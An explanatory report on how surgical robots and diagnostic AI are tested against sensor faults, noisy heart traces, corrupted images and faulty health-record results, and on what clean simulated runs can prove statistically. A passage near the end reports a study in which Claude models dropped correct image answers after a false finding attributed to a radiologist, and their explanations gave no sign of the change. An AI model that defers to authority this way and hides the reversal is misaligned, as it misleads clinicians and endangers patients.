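A replica can also cover the room around the patient. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (November 2026) describes work that the computer scientist Mathias Unberath presented at a conference in Las Vegas. His team builds a three-dimensional copy of an operating room from recordings of the real one. The software can show the room from any position, including the view from a robot's cameras as it moves.

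In the demonstration, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left over after a procedure, not perform surgery. The researchers tried many variations in the replica, selected one version of the software and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room, where the robot used its own sensors to find the objects and plan its actions.

The replica would suit tests of a blocked view or a change in lighting, both of which Health Data Management says could affect what a robot perceives. A tester could also imitate a knock to the camera's mounting by shifting the simulated camera a centimetre without updating its position in the robot's software. But success at picking up bottles with a shifted camera would be little evidence of how the robot would perform in surgery, because bottles keep their shape and stay in place, and the robot can repeat a failed grasp.

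Unberath also showed a robot carrying out part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, whereas the SRT-H experiments used organs rather than live animals. Breathing, bleeding and smoke can all affect a camera in a live animal. As in a clinical trial, though, researchers who only wait for these disturbances can't choose when they occur.

### Tests on physical robots

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Physical hardware | Who or what chose the movements |
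|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2015 campaign | Values and packets in the control software | All 2,146 runs | A person, in advance |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2015 simulator | Console, encoder and motor packets | 110 faults, with 5,500 more in simulation | A person, in advance |
| Yasar and colleagues, 2019 | Commanded position and gripper angle | All test runs | A person, in advance |
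| Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020 | Commanded position and gripper angle | None of the injected faults | A person, in advance |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Appearance of the tissue | Pig organs outside the body | Learned policy |
| Zbinden and colleagues, 2025 | Policy, amount of training and starting image | Each simulated result has a real counterpart | Learned policy |
| Johns Hopkins replica, 2026 | Conditions in the room | One software version in a mock room | The robot's own software |

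The seven experiments injected faults only into robots that repeated human movements. The robots that chose their own movements had working sensors, so none of the experiments injected sensor faults into a fully autonomous surgical policy. Other researchers may have published such tests, and a manufacturer could have run them privately.

The RAVEN II experiments used recorded movements, which continue in the same way whatever the camera shows, so the results can't show whether an autonomous policy would repeat a grasp because its image has frozen. The safety checks may carry over better, since a limit on motor current works the same way whether a person or a policy gives the command. But that limit wouldn't stop a policy from cutting the wrong duct, because the cut requires no unusual current.

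One obstacle to physical fault-injection tests is the number of organs they need. Testing a system like SRT-H with four image faults at each of 17 steps, on the endoscope and the wrist cameras separately, with ten repeats, would take 1,360 runs. A robot can't cut the same duct twice, so many of those runs would need a fresh gallbladder, and SRT-H's whole evaluation used eight. A learned simulator could help select which runs to do physically, provided that its makers first train it on real attempts in which a camera failed. Otherwise its predictions are likely to be too optimistic, as Zbinden and colleagues found when they left failures out of the training data.

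## Degraded inputs and autonomous diagnostic AI

Surgical robots always work in a feedback loop, but many diagnostic systems don't, so testers first need to find out whether the software's output can affect its next input.

### When a diagnostic system is in a loop

A program that reads one stored X-ray and returns one answer has no feedback loop. A blurred image may lead to a wrong answer, but that answer can't change the image, so a replay test is enough.

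When a diagnostic system requests another photograph, a person has to take it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a trial in which IDx-DR checked the quality of each retinal photograph and guided the operator to retake poor ones. A retake helps if the patient blinked, but a smear on the lens will spoil every attempt. Repeated attempts also give the system more chances to accept a bad image. If a quality check wrongly accepts 20% of poor images and its errors are independent, it has a 49% chance of accepting at least one of three poor images.

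Software that guides an ultrasound probe affects its own input more directly, because it analyses the live image and shows the operator which way to tilt or slide the probe. If one edge of the probe loses contact with the skin, it casts a shadow on the image. Software that misreads the shadow as a bad angle may prompt a tilt that lifts the edge further and widens the shadow. A recorded scan can't reveal this problem, because the software's instructions don't change the recorded images.

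A bad result can have the widest effect on an agent that orders further tests, because it can change which evidence the agent collects. For example, blood cells that burst in a sample tube release potassium, which can make a healthy patient's result look dangerously high. The agent might then order heart and kidney tests but never the repeat blood sample that would expose the error. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases into simulations in which an agent asks questions and orders tests. A gatekeeper program reveals only the findings that the agent requests, and another program judges the final diagnosis.

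### Adding noise to heart traces

Moody, Muldrow and Mark published a noise test for heart-monitoring software in 1984, and researchers still use it. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* describes how they built it:

1. They recorded physically active volunteers with electrodes placed where the heart's signal was not visible, which gave them recordings of noise alone.
2. They separated three kinds of noise: a wandering baseline, muscle activity and electrode movement.
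3. They added the electrode noise to two clean half-hour heart traces at six strengths.
4. They left the first five minutes of each trace clean, then alternated two noisy minutes with two clean ones.

Testers run a heartbeat detector on the 12 resulting traces and compare its output with the beat labels from the clean originals. The labels remain correct even where noise makes a trace unreadable. Electrode movement is the hardest of the three kinds of noise to handle because it can look like extra heartbeats and simple filters don't remove it.

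The strength of the noise is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

The signal's power ranges from about 250 times that of the noise at the mildest setting (24 dB) to about a quarter of the noise's power at the harshest (−6 dB).

Averages over all 12 traces can hide how badly a detector does on the worst one. In *A reproducible benchmark of QRS detection algorithms across diverse ECG datasets*, the widely used Pan-Tompkins detector had an F1 score of 0.91 overall but only 0.54 on one of the noisiest traces. It missed 1,197 beats on that trace, more than half of the total. Only about 13 of the 30 minutes contained added noise, so some of the missed beats were probably in clean minutes. The detector adjusts its threshold to the height of recent peaks, so a burst of noise can make it miss normal beats afterwards. Testers should therefore keep recording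 after the noise stops, even when the software has no influence on the patient.

How much noise is acceptable also depends on the measurement. Firoozabadi, Gregg and Babaeizadeh, researchers at Philips, created 3,193 noisy heart traces and set a separate noise limit for each of several measurements. They warned that a single limit would either admit invalid measurements or reject valid ones. A trace might be good enough to count heartbeats, for example, but too noisy to show the small shift that suggests a heart attack.

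### Corrupting images

Image tests also start with clean data and known answers. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a set of medical images with seven kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions are motion blur, zoom blur, two types of noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixel size. Testers run the software on an original image and its 35 altered copies to find the severity at which its answers start to go wrong.

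Equal steps in severity are hard to define. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets its severity levels using the structural similarity index, which is 1 when two images are identical. The mildest level covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98, and the most severe covers 0.50 to 0.59. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) instead uses three levels that experts calibrated.

An image similarity index is a poor measure of lost diagnostic information. The earliest sign of diabetic eye disease is often a red dot a few pixels wide. A smudge that hides the dot barely changes the index, while a slight rotation can lower the index substantially and leave the dot visible. When a corruption hides the only sign of disease, the software should decline to answer, but a test that scores only accuracy would count that as a mistake.

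Testers can imitate a different scanner or camera by changing sharpness, colour, noise and field of view together. *MedFM-Robust* also adds faults specific to each type of scan, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT images. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a study of real equipment changes by Mårtensson and colleagues, in which a model for MRI scans did much worse on scanners and settings that differed from its training data. Scanning the same patients on two different machines would be a better test than a simulated change, but it takes more time.

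Synthetically corrupted images come with a known answer, an exact measure of how severe the corruption is, and a clean copy for comparison, which naturally poor images usually lack. But the corruption usually doesn't depend on who the patient is. If software blurs images at random, sick and healthy people are equally likely to have a bad one.

### A screening example

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 10% of them have the disease. Among both the sick and the healthy, 5% have a degraded image. The software detects 90% of cases on clean images and 60% on degraded ones.

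The programme then adds a quality gate, which rejects 80% of degraded images and 2% of clean ones. Rejection is a form of abstention, in which the system gives no result.

| Image | People with disease | Missed without the gate | Rejected by the gate | Missed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 950 | 95 | 19 | 93 |
| Degraded | 50 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 | 59 | 97 |

Without the gate, the software's overall sensitivity (the share of disease it detects) is 88.5%, only 1.5 percentage points lower than on clean images. But a sick person with a degraded image is four times as likely to get a false all-clear as one with a clean image. The gate cuts these silent failures on degraded images from 20 to 4.

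The gate rejects 590 people in total, including 190 with clean images. Of the 590, 59 have the disease, and the software would have detected it in 41 of them without the gate. If none of the 59 were examined again, 156 people with the disease would go undiagnosed, compared with 115 without the gate. Follow-up exams have to detect the disease in about 70% of the 59 to keep the gate from increasing the number of missed diagnoses.

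That may be hard to achieve. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, followed up 64 people whom a clinic in Punjab, India, had referred after AI screening. Of the 28 they reached by phone, only nine had followed the advice. The people referred had been told they might have disease, so people who hear only that a photograph failed may be even less likely to return.

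### When disease and poor images go together

The example assumes that disease and image quality are independent, but in retinal screening they often aren't. Cataracts blur the photograph and are more common in older people and people with diabetes, who are also at greater risk of retinal disease.

Suppose that 5% of all images are still degraded, but the figure is 20% among people with the disease. The software and gate stay the same:

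| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| People with disease and a degraded image | 50 | 200 |
| Missed without the gate | 115 | 160 |
| People with disease among the 590 rejected | 59 | 176 |
| Missed with the gate | 97 | 94 |
| Sensitivity on accepted images | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Share of all disease the software detects with the gate | 84.4% | 73.0% |

Misses with the gate are slightly lower in the linked case, and sensitivity on accepted images hardly changes. But the software detects only 73% of all disease, because the gate rejects so many sick people. About 30% of the rejected people have the disease, compared with 10% of everyone screened. An unreadable photograph is therefore a reason to see a specialist soon rather than wait for next year's screening.

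Studies that leave out unreadable images would miss most of this difference. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found nearly 31 such studies of retinal AI. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, likewise evaluated detection of serious disease among participants with gradable images.

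Tests that corrupt images at random would also miss a link between illness and poor image quality, because they degrade images from sick and healthy patients equally often. Testers could corrupt images from sick patients more often, but they would need field data to know how much more often.

### Unreadable images in retinal screening

Strict rules partly explain the largest failure rate among recent field studies of IDx-DR and similar systems. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) followed 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The study did not allow staff to widen patients' pupils with drops or retake photographs that the software had rejected. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so 63.4% received a result.

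In a Spanish study, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, 99.8% of the 1,996 images were good enough to grade, although the pupils were also undilated. Equipment, patients and staff all affect these rates. In the German study, staff failed to obtain a full set of images from 40% of the 47 patients photographed with one of the two cameras. A medical student's rate of unreadable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days. A test with a fixed rate of bad images would not reproduce this variation.

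In the German results, image quality was also linked to disease. Staff could not obtain a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The software rejected images from 61% of 18 patients whose right eye was clouded by cataract. IDx-DR detected 94.4% of severe disease among patients with readable images, but its sensitivity fell when Hunfeld and colleagues included patients without readable images.

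Age had a similar effect in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4,537 patients screened with Google's ARDA software. The software rejected the images of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger patients. Staff had taken up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if none was readable.

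ARDA's gate rejected 20.9% of images, while human graders considered 13.1% unreadable. The developers had made the gate strict to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses, and the programme referred patients with unreadable images to a specialist.

Duggal and colleagues found the opposite problem. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, and the software rejected only 8% of those 50. Cataracts clouded 21 of the 50, but none of the eyes the software rejected had a cataract.

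Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested another system, RetinaLyze, at ten Danish clinics. RetinaLyze can mark an image as too poor to analyse, but it didn't reject any, although human graders considered 18.6% unreadable. The software detected disease in 14 of 19 affected images, and in 12 of 15 once the researchers had excluded the poor ones. It therefore missed disease in two of the four poor-quality affected images without flagging them. Sensitivity was 80.0% without the poor images and 73.7% with them. A synthetic blur test would predict a drop, but four images are far too few to show whether it would predict the size.

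Dilating a patient's pupils can prevent some unreadable images. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a Sri Lankan study that predates the current systems, 31.0% of patients had at least one unreadable eye. After staff dilated the pupils with drops, the figure fell to 11.4%. However, the drops don't remove cataracts, and Hunfeld and colleagues avoided using them because they can endanger patients at risk of a sudden rise in eye pressure.

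### Confidence on degraded images

Software can abstain when a quality gate rejects the input, or when its confidence in an answer is below a set threshold. A confidence threshold works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, 90% of answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

A diagnostic program can appear well calibrated on average but be overconfident on degraded images. Suppose it always reports 90% confidence but is right on 90% of clean images and only 60% of degraded ones. If 5% of images are degraded, it is right 88.5% of the time overall, which is close to its stated confidence. A rule that withholds answers below 80% confidence would never apply, even to the degraded images. If the program's confidence on those images fell to 60%, the rule would withhold its answers for all of them.

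Testers therefore need to check calibration separately at each severity level. *MedQ-Deg* analyses confidence on degraded images, and *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* combines corruption tests with calibration for software that outlines brain tumours. Quality gates also need their own tests. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses the MediMeta-C corruptions to evaluate AI models as judges of image quality.

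Neither kind of abstention will reliably catch a sharp scan filed under the wrong patient's name, because the image itself is good. The software may read it correctly and still assign the diagnosis to the wrong patient.

### Diagnostic agents given faulty results

For an agent based on a language model, test results and patient records serve as sensor readings. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into a simulated health record while agents looked up results and placed orders. The faults included an out-of-date value, another patient's results, a conflicting preliminary result, and a service error. An out-of-date value resembles a frozen sensor's reading because both were once correct.

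The judge checked the agent's answer, whether the agent had made the required changes to the record, and whether it had made any forbidden ones. On tasks that an agent could complete when there were no faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with faults, depending on the model. These were small open models, so larger ones might do better.

In one fault, the agent placed an order and then received a timeout message that was the same whether or not the order had gone through. When the researchers had one model retry automatically, it created duplicate orders in 51 of the 60 runs in which the first order had succeeded. In a hospital, a duplicate drug order could lead to a double dose.

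Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, a program that checks patient identity, retrieves the authoritative result and compares the record before and after an order. It raised the same model's success rate with faults from 44.8% to 88.6%. But when the record was slow to show a completed order, all four models tested with MedGuard failed every run. In another set of tasks, MedGuard cut one model's runs with forbidden changes from 12 to zero, partly because the agent did less, as a robot would if it stopped at every irregularity. Its successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732.

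An agent can also look robust because it ignores the results it is given. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an agent that put the correct diagnosis first in 20.7% of cases with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none. Corrupting those results would hardly have lowered its score. *ClinVerse* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed stable when the researchers replaced 10% or 20% of examination values with predicted ones, but warns that individual patients could still have been affected. Testers should therefore also run the agent without the results. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the corruption test is weak evidence of how it handles false results.

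The simulated clinic can also make an agent look better than it is. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* examined 175 cases in which laboratory results usually matter. When the results came from a simulator that knew the diagnosis, a stronger agent included the correct diagnosis in its top five more often than it did with the patients' real results, by 8 percentage points. The researchers chose this subset after the main test, so the finding needs confirmation.

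Patients' answers can also be degraded inputs. In *VeriSim* (2026), one simulated communication barrier reduced a language model's diagnostic accuracy by 9.7 percentage points.

A wrong diagnosis after a false test result can have different causes. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent's later actions determine whether it ever receives evidence against the false result. Suppose two agents see the same false potassium reading and make the same wrong diagnosis. The first repeated the test and disregarded the normal result, while the second never repeated the test. The first agent needs to weigh evidence better, and the second needs a rule to repeat surprising tests.

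*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added a weak or strong misleading finding to 1,050 cases, either early on or immediately before or after the decisive evidence. Each case kept its correct evidence, so the researchers could compare the effects of strength and timing without changing the correct diagnosis.

How a false finding reaches an agent may matter as much as its content. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four of Anthropic's Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. After answering, a model could receive a false finding from an image-analysis tool or in a quoted statement attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came from the tool and in 10 of 13 when it came from the radiologist's statement. The study was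 small, and the two versions differed in format as well as source, so it can't show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference.

The models also didn't always call the tool, so they sometimes never received the false finding. Claude Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of 15 eligible cases, and Roy and colleagues counted the other seven as correct. Excluding those seven raises the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 20.0% to 37.5%. Tian and colleagues would not have counted runs like those seven as safe in their robot tests.

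Telling the models to check automated findings against the image seemed to help. The rate for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 83.3% to 50.0%, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) acknowledges that its chest X-ray agent may pass on errors from the tools it uses, and leaves abstention to future work.

The models' explanations rarely mentioned that their answers had changed. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as having its normal domed shape. After the false statement, it described the diaphragm in the same image as flattened, in agreement with the radiologist. A clinician who read only the final explanation would find a confident description of the image and no sign of the earlier answer.

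## What a passed set of simulated tests proves

Suppose a surgical robot goes through 3,000 simulated runs, each with one sensor fault, and never injures the virtual patient. Its maker would like to conclude that sensor faults will rarely injure real patients. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The fault list includes the faults that will happen in hospitals.
2. The injected faults resemble the real ones.
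3. The simulated robot and patient respond as real ones do.
4. The software tested is the software deployed.
5. The pass criterion tracks harm to patients.
6. The testers made enough runs.

Whether there were enough runs is largely a matter of arithmetic. The other premises need evidence from outside the simulation.

### Missing and unrealistic faults

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that a set of tests includes. Testers can easily show that they ran every combination on their own list, but showing that the list covers what happens in hospitals is much harder. As a check, two teams can write lists separately. If one team lists 40 faults, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both, then the first team found 80% of the second team's faults. If its 40 faults are also 80% of all faults, there are about 50 in total, and the two lists together contain 46. The true total is probably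 higher, because both teams will think of a loose cable and neither may think of a bent mounting that shifts a sensor and its backup together.

A set of tests can also include the right fault but not simulate it at the moment when it matters. On the RAVEN II, an intermittent speed fault drove an instrument into the floor of the workspace, but only during start-up.

The best evidence that injected faults are realistic is a recording of real ones, like the electrode noise that researchers recorded from active volunteers for the heart-trace test. Without recordings, testers may have to rely on a specification. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to the position it perceived for a nearby vehicle. They used the most noise that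 a safety requirement might allow, instead of measuring a real sensor's noise, and argued that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe.

That argument covers the size of the errors but not their pattern. The noise model is centred on zero and scores the error at each time step separately, whereas a sensor knocked out of place is wrong in the same direction every time. If errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of 100 in a row to the left is about 1 in 10³⁰. Random sampling from such a model would practically never produce the persistent one-sided error that a loose bracket can cause.

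### The simulator, the software and the pass criterion

Comparisons with real robots, tissue and patients can support the assumption that a simulation responds realistically. That assumption fails for NVIDIA's catheter simulation if the hazard is a punctured artery, because the simulated vessel walls are rigid and can't tear.

A maker can show that the deployed software is the software it tested by recording the exact version and repeating the tests after every change. Even a small update can change the result. In the earlier example of an instrument moving towards tissue, the swings died out with a sensor delay of 150 ms but injured the patient at 160 ms. A system that passed at 150 ms would therefore fail after an update that smoothed the readings and added 10 ms of delay.

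Fixing a bug can undermine the confidence gained from earlier tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. Regaining confidence requires running the repaired program for a long time without failure. The paper adds that reliability always refers to a particular environment, so the same software may be less reliable in a hospital that uses it differently.

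Pass criteria usually concern quantities a simulator can calculate, such as distance or force, while patients care about bleeding, infection and death. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, describe statistical models that convert engineering results into clinical ones. One links the rate of complications to how far the tip of a nerve-stimulation lead moves. However, they knew of no one who had validated such a model on independent data.

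The pass criterion may miss an injury even when the simulated distances are accurate. A hot cautery hook that stops 1 mm short of the bile duct passes a rule against touching it, but heat may still damage the duct, and the leak may not appear until days later.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

If a faulted run has probability *p* of causing a hazard, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

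*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. If the true hazard rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no hazards, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. Medical researchers use the rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm.

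For 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.1% per faulted run. To convert it to a rate per procedure, testers multiply it by how often the fault occurs. If it occurs in 1 of 500 procedures, the bound is 0.001 × 0.002, or 2 hazards per million procedures. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Clean runs | Fault occurs in | Other assumption | Upper bound per million procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
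| 3,000 | 1 of 500 procedures | All the premises hold | 2 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 50 procedures | All the premises hold | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 500 procedures | The simulator understates the hazard rate by one percentage point | 22 |
| 300,000 | 1 of 500 procedures | The simulator understates the hazard rate by one percentage point | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 500 procedures | 5% of real faults are missing from the list, and all of them cause hazards | 102 |

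A simulator error of one percentage point raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 1.1% of faulted runs. Running 100 times as many tests barely lowers that bound, because the extra runs repeat the same error. One point is a modest error. The generative simulator that researchers compared with a da Vinci research robot overstated task success by an average of 14 points, although failing a task isn't the same as causing a hazard.

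The last row is a worst case, since many unlisted faults would be harmless. But it shows why looking for missing faults may improve safety more than repeating tests of known ones. The frequency of 1 in 500 has to come from data on real parts.

The upper bound is not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects not observed in a trial look more common than they are.

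The calculation also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the faults that occur in practice. A grid that tests every combination of fault, size and timing once is useful for finding failures, but it gives a rare, severe drift as many runs as a common dropout. The share of grid runs that fail therefore doesn't estimate how often real faults would cause a hazard.

### When the runs are not independent

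Suppose testers make the 3,000 runs by starting from 30 recorded operations and injecting 100 similar faults into each. If runs from the same operation tend to pass or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 independent results. The upper bound is then about 10%, 100 times as high.

More testing adds no confidence if every result is certain to repeat the first. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which each result can depend on the previous one, and this repetition is the strongest possible dependence. Software that fails more than once in 10,000 uses could then have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

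They also calculate how confident a cautious assessor should be in a nuclear safety system that keeps passing its tests. The assessor thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because software with even a small failure rate should eventually fail an independent test, so a very long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures.

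The result is deliberately pessimistic, and Salako and Zhao's preliminary work suggests that the problem is much smaller if the assessor also allows for the possibility that the software has no faults. Testers can also address part of the doubt by running the tests on a version of the software with a known dangerous bug. If that version passes, the real software's clean runs are very weak evidence that it is safe.

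### Searching for rare failures

Random testing finds rare hazards slowly. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the number of runs needed grows roughly as 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the rare event. If one faulted run in 100,000 causes a hazard, testers can expect to make about 100,000 random runs before they see one.

Testers can search for the smallest fault that does harm. Suppose a sensor bias of 1 mm is harmless and a bias of 9 mm injures the virtual patient. Testers try 5 mm, then 3 mm or 7 mm depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. After eight tries they know the limit to within about 0.03 mm. If the limit is 4 mm and the sensor's error has never exceeded 0.5 mm, the robot has a large safety margin. Testers can establish this without knowing how often each error occurs.

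The halving method assumes that larger faults are always more dangerous, but a safety check may stop the robot after a large jump and miss a smaller one. A 9 mm bias could then be safe while a 5 mm bias causes an injury. Testers should try a range of fault sizes before they start halving.

Adaptive stress testing searches for a sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure:

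1. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in one sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies it, and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports how likely that disturbance was and whether the system has failed.
4. The search program receives a reward that favours likely disturbances and failures, then chooses the next disturbance.

Over many runs, the search learns to find the most likely failures. Warner and colleagues also penalised runs without a collision, more heavily the farther apart the vehicles stayed, so that near misses guided the search. For a surgical robot, the penalty could depend on the distance between the instrument and an artery.

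The method has already contributed to a certification. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), researchers used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They reported several kinds of near collision to the developers, and their results became part of the case for accepting the system.

Warner and colleagues compared random testing with two search methods on the truck software. The truck never hit the other vehicle in 2,000 random runs, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing. The second search method repeatedly kept the most dangerous 30% of noise patterns and trained a generative model to produce more like them. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but these crashes were more varied and involved noise that was more likely to occur.

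The crashes from adaptive stress testing followed similar patterns. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports that methods for finding failures often settle on a single type of failure. A maker that fixes that type and stops searching may leave others in place.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

The truck didn't crash in any of the 2,000 random runs, which puts its crash rate under the assumed noise below about 0.15% by the rule of three. It crashed in 94.6% of the search's runs, more than 600 times as often. The two figures don't conflict, because the search was designed to select noise that would make the truck crash.

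*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses separate measures for the share of tested cases that fail and the estimated probability of failure.

Importance sampling can produce a rate from deliberately biased tests. Testers choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

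estimated hazard rate = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the fault in run *i*, *p* is its probability in practice and *q* is its probability in the test. The value of *hᵢ* is 1 if the run causes a hazard and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a robot spends 1% of an operation cutting beside an artery, and its camera is equally likely to freeze at any time. Testers place half of the freezes in that 1%. Of 1,000 runs, 500 have a freeze beside the artery, and 50 of these injure the patient. The other 500 runs cause no injuries. The uncorrected injury rate is 5%. To correct for the extra freezes beside the artery, testers weight each of those runs by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. The corrected rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. In 1,000 runs with randomly timed freezes, testers would expect about ten freezes beside the artery and one injury, which is too few for a good estimate.

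Too much bias makes the estimate unreliable. If testers place 999 of the 1,000 freezes beside the artery, the single run elsewhere has a weight of 990. If that run passes, the estimate relies on one run for 99% of the operation. If it fails, the estimated hazard rate rises to about 99%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It arises when the tests rarely sample failures that are reasonably likely in practice.

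Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. For example, if 10% of faulted runs bring the instrument within 3 mm of an artery, 10% of those bring it within 1 mm and 10% of those hit the artery, the hazard rate is 0.1%. Testers need far fewer runs to estimate each step than to estimate the whole event directly. The method is less useful if no near miss precedes the hazard, such as when a gripper suddenly releases a clamped vessel.

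*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed margin of error for a limited number of runs. The guarantee covers chance variation in the sampling but not errors in *p*, which also has to come from real data.

### What one failure can refute

A maker may claim that no single camera freeze will make its robot cut an artery. No number of passed tests can prove this, and passes support it only if the tests represent everything the robot will meet. One simulated run in which a freeze makes the robot cut an artery refutes the claim if that run is realistic, even if the fault list is incomplete or there were few runs.

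A simulated failure is credible if the records and a fault-free run confirm that the fault caused it, the fault could occur in a hospital, and real hardware or a second simulator gives the same result. Even a realistic failure needs interpretation, because the system may have had no way to avoid it. Warner and colleagues attributed five of the nine crashes from their second search to the planning software and classified the other four as unavoidable because the truck couldn't have braked hard enough.

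One failed run doesn't necessarily refute a claim about rates. If one of 3,000 random runs causes a hazard, the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is about 0.16%, compared with 0.1% if none do. That still supports the claim that fewer than 0.2% of faulted runs are dangerous.

After fixing the cause of a failure, the maker should repeat the old runs and add a new set of random ones, rather than just replace that one failure with a pass. The repaired program is new software, and the engineers fixed it with that particular test in mind.

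### Limits on proving very high reliability

Some reliability targets require too many simulated runs to be practical, even if every run is perfectly realistic. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

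Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If someone starts with no particular belief about a program's reliability and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours before there was an even chance of a billion more.

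Surgical robots may not need extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that a moderately dependable robot could often reduce risk, because human surgeons also make mistakes. Showing that hazards occur less than once per million operations would require about 3 million simulated operations without a hazard, by the rule of three. If each operation takes two hours, 1,000 computers running in real time would finish in about eight months. That is expensive but feasible, although a limit of one per billion would take 1,000 times as long.

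Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets their flight target, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. A program that reads retinal photographs is closer to the second kind than a robot that reads its sensors 1,000 times a second is. The main limit on testing the retinal program is more likely to be the supply of different photographs with reliable diagnoses.

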